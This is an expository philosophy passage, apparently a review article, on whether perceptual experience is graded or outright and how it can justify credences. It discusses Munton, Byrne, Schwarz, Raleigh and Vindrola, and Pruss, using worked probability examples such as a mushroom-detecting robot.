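If experience is graded, the gap in Jeffrey's account is easy to fill. Your credence that the cloth is green should be .7 because your experience presents it as green with a confidence of .7. Munton compares this to David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which someone who knows only that a coin has a .5 chance of landing heads should have credence .5 in heads. She adds that your credence is less justified the further it departs from the confidence of a well-calibrated experience.

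Matching gives the right result for the repeated glimpse. If your experience assigns .6 to green both times, your credence stays at .6. But it also stays at .6 if you look at the cloth from two different angles and each view assigns .6 to green, although the second view seems to give you some extra evidence.

Raleigh and Vindrola object more generally that the right response depends on what you already know. If you have measured the Müller-Lyer lines, you should not match your credence about their lengths to how they look. Limiting the rule to cases where your other information has no bearing on the proposition does not solve the problem. Suppose you know that the light in a room is red, and a sock from a drawer looks red to you with a confidence of .9. The colour of the light has no bearing by itself on the colour of the sock, so the limited rule still applies. But every sock would look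 red in that light, so if a fifth of the socks in the drawer are red, your credence should stay at about .2.

Munton says her account covers the justification experience provides when there is no such defeating information. This is reasonable, since a friend's testimony can also justify a belief until you learn that she was joking. But adults nearly always know something relevant to what they see, so matching will seldom settle what their credence should be. Perceptual confidence could still be one contribution among several, but combining them would require a further rule. Raleigh and Vindrola acknowledge that their own side has no such rule either.

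They also doubt that a single scale in experience could explain everything about justification that comes in degrees. If one good forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance of rain, your credence in rain should be about .75. If ten good forecasters independently give the same figure, your credence should stay at about .75, but it is better justified. Similarly, a box might move from the edge of your vision to the centre in under a second or in ten seconds. Your credence that there is a box might reach the same level both times, but the slower experience justifies it better. If your credence and how well justified it is can vary separately, Munton's degrees could explain either one but not both.

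### Byrne's case against credences

Byrne accepts that outright experience and credence fit together badly, and concludes that credence is the one to give up. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Experience is an outright attitude to propositions about your surroundings.
2. If you ex that the tomato is red, and you respond to evidence by adjusting credences, your experience should support some particular credence that it is red.
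3. That credence cannot be 1, which would be too dogmatic.
4. Any lower figure would be arbitrary.
5. So experience leads directly to outright belief and not to a credence.
6. Credences could then come only from what you already believe or know, for example that a coin has a .5 chance of landing heads.
7. But if you know such things, you can reason about probabilities directly, and credences have nothing left to do.
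8. So there is reason to doubt that there are any credences.

A credence of 1 remains dogmatic under Jeffrey's rule. If you are certain that the tomato is red, you are certain of it given each of the alternatives E1, ..., En, so your new credence is x1 + ... + xn, which is 1 again. Outright belief avoids the problem because it is not maximal certainty. If a knowledgeable friend tells you that the tomato is red, you can believe her without choosing a number, and change your mind if you learn that she was mistaken.

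Even if it would be redundant to posit both beliefs and credences, it does not follow that we should give up credences rather than beliefs. We can explain why Titania opened the fridge by saying either that she believed there was beer in it or that she had a high credence that there was. Jeffrey thought we had little remaining use for the ordinary notion of belief. Byrne replies that someone who gives up belief will probably have to give up knowledge too, and therefore learning, since to learn something is to come to know it.

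He also offers evidence from psychology. If our minds updated credences by Bayes' theorem, one might expect us to be good at problems stated in probabilities, but people often do badly at them. In 2012, 60 of 97 British members of Parliament gave a wrong answer when asked for the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses. People also do badly when they have to combine the probability of a disease with the reliability of a test. They do better when such problems are stated in frequencies. For example, if 10 people in 1,000 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 99 of the other 990, then 8 of the 107 people who test positive have cancer, or about 7 per cent.

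A defender of credences could reply that credences guide action but are of little use for arithmetic. Byrne therefore turns to an experiment in which chimpanzees chose a can from one of two groups. For example, two of six cans in one group might contain a treat, and one of two in the other. The chimpanzees did better than chance, but they gave no special weight to an option that guaranteed a treat. Byrne thinks this shows only rudimentary judgements of probability, but the result seems equally consistent with rudimentary credences.

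His argument from memory is harder to answer. If you have credences, you must be able to store them and recall them later, presumably as feelings of confidence, such as feeling unsure that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland. But there is evidence that such feelings depend on things like how easily an answer comes to you, and there is no reason why a stored credence of .5 should be harder to retrieve than one of .9. So the feeling is probably not a remembered credence. People may still store credences without being able to feel how strong they are.

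Byrne ends his paper with the words "There are no credences. Probably." If we agree with him, we have to redescribe every case of partial confidence as an outright belief, usually about probabilities. Carr's example of the biased coin is a reason to doubt that this can always be done. Decision theory, according to which people should weigh outcomes by their credences, would also need a new foundation.

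*I hear you feel confident* presents evidence for the opposing view that beliefs and credences are distinct and equally fundamental. When we think about other people's minds, we seem to treat their credences somewhat like emotions, with a feeling as well as a content, and their beliefs as representations without a feeling. This suggests that the distinction is deeply rooted in how we understand each other. It is weaker evidence that people actually have both kinds of state, since we could be wrong about how minds work.

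### Graded belief from outright experience

The fourth step of Byrne's argument is open to question even if experience is always outright. A degree of belief can depend on both what you see and what you already expect, in which case it need not be arbitrary. Schwarz illustrates this with an imaginary robot that looks for mushrooms. Different scenes can cause the same signal in its sensors, as they can in our eyes. If each signal came with fixed probabilities for the scenes that might have caused it, a new signal would erase what the robot had already learned. It is better for the robot to have a probability for each signal given each scene.

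Suppose that a mushroom causes a certain signal with probability .8, and a pebble causes it with probability .2. In a field where a tenth of the objects are mushrooms and the rest are pebbles, the robot's credence that it has found a mushroom should be

(.8 × .1) / (.8 × .1 + .2 × .9) = .08/.26 ≈ .31

In a wood where half of these objects are mushrooms, the same signal supports a credence of .8. The signal itself has no degree of confidence, but there is a right credence to form in response to it in each place, which depends on how common mushrooms are there.

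The robot does become certain of something, because it conditionalizes on an element of its belief system that stands for the signal. Schwarz points out that this element could be a bare label, such as "A", and need not describe anything in the robot's sensors. He suggests that human experience might also make us certain of propositions in an extra, "imaginary" dimension. Such certainty would not be the dogmatism that worries Byrne, since a robot that is certain of "A" can still change its mind about mushrooms. But it gives little support to the propositional view, which says that experience represents propositions about our surroundings.

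Defenders of that view can use the robot's method without its labels. They can say that you ex outright that there is a mushroom, and that your credence depends on how often experiences like this occur when there is a mushroom and when there isn't. Your brain could take account of these frequencies even if you had no opinion about them. Siegel describes a similar arrangement, in which an experience presents a line as having one definite orientation while an unconscious state registers how reliable that estimate is.

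Raleigh and Vindrola go further and argue that outright contents can sometimes support particular credences without any background beliefs. If all you know about a coin is that it landed either heads or tails, it seems reasonable to have credence .5 in each, although "heads or tails" contains no probabilities. If you know only that a stick is about a metre long, you might reasonably give more credence to lengths near one metre than to those further away. Similarly, a blurred photograph of a table may make you most confident that the edge is near the middle of the blur, although the photograph itself contains no degrees of confidence.

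The coin example is less helpful than it looks, because an even division depends on how you list the possibilities. If you know only that a cloth is crimson, scarlet or blue, you might give each shade a credence of one third, or you might give half to red and half to blue. Your response to the photograph may also rely on long experience with blurred pictures. Raleigh and Vindrola admit that they have no full theory of how such contents support credences, but they need only show that a graded response does not *require* a graded experience. The mushroom example supports this claim, although the robot in it also relies on its expectations. Siegel is less optimistic, and denies that anyone can form credences just by taking experience at face value.

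Suppose that in thin fog Elmer's experience represents a trunk with branches, and in thick fog only a dark upright shape. If he knows that six in ten such shapes on his street are trees and the others are telephone poles, his credence that he is looking at a tree should be close to 1 in the thin fog and about .6 in the thick fog. In both cases, his experience can represent these features outright, without assigning them probabilities. This fits Denison's (2017) observation that on a foggy day you can confidently report the mist and a dark shape, and become less confident only when asked what the shape is.

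Munton could object that Elmer's justification now depends on what he knows about telephone poles, so it isn't direct. That seems acceptable here, since someone who knew that the street had no poles should be more confident of a tree. A better example for her would be two experiences that represent exactly the same things outright but support different credences in people with the same background information. The oval at the edge of vision might be such a case, if Morrison is right about it, but the fog is not.

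### What a probabilistic perceiver could know

Pruss's creature has no outright experience of a dog on which to base its beliefs. On Munton's account, its vision can directly justify a credence of .93 that the animal is a dog, unless it has other relevant information. That credence doesn't amount to knowledge that the animal is a dog. If the creature treated every credence of .93 as knowledge, it might claim to know of each of ten animals that it was a dog. If the cases were independent, the probability that all ten were dogs would be only .93^10, or about .48.

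Byrne can still say that the creature knows the animal is *probably* a dog, as long as it believes this outright. Moss would allow more, because she thinks states with probabilistic contents can themselves be knowledge. Raleigh and Vindrola report her argument that if experience has such contents too, it can give us probabilistic knowledge that doesn't depend on anything we knew before. The creature could then know by sight what it sees, even though the content of that knowledge would be neither true nor false of the world.

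The creature's probabilities for the four kinds of animal add up to 1. If it adopted them as its credences, it would be certain that the animal is one of the four, and no later evidence could persuade it that the animal was a sheep instead. So even a creature whose vision supplies exact probabilities should not always adopt them as its credences.

Suppose a creature sees an animal that is either a dog or a coyote. The animal's appearance is twice as likely if it is a dog, and the area has three dogs for every coyote. If the creature's visual system takes both facts into account, it gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a dog, or a probability of about .86. If the creature then treated this as fresh evidence and combined it with its own knowledge of how common dogs are, it would count that fact twice and arrive at 18 to 1, or about .95. To use its vision well, the creature needs a mind that is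 somehow adjusted to what its visual system has already taken into account. The same is true of us if Morrison is right about human experience.

The creature does not seem to need outright beliefs about its surroundings. It can choose whether to approach the animal by weighing the outcomes, and Schwarz's robot can update its opinions about mushrooms without believing outright that any particular thing is a mushroom. But outright beliefs would simplify its reasoning. Byrne describes believing something as treating it as settled, so that one can rely on it in further reasoning. If the creature sees ten animals, each of which could be any of four kinds, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. It could ignore most of these if the animals' kinds were independent, but not if, say, wolves tended to travel together. If the creature took it as settled that the first nine were dogs, only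 four possibilities would remain, but it might be wrong about one of the nine.

Byrne's argument that credences are idle assumes that experience is outright, so it does not apply to the creature. When the creature sees the animal, the figure of .93 is not arbitrary. Byrne could still say that the creature responds by believing outright that the animal is probably a dog, and so needs credences no more than we do. But if its perception is itself a graded attitude to "it is a dog", a credence is the simpler response, because the creature can have one without thinking about probabilities.
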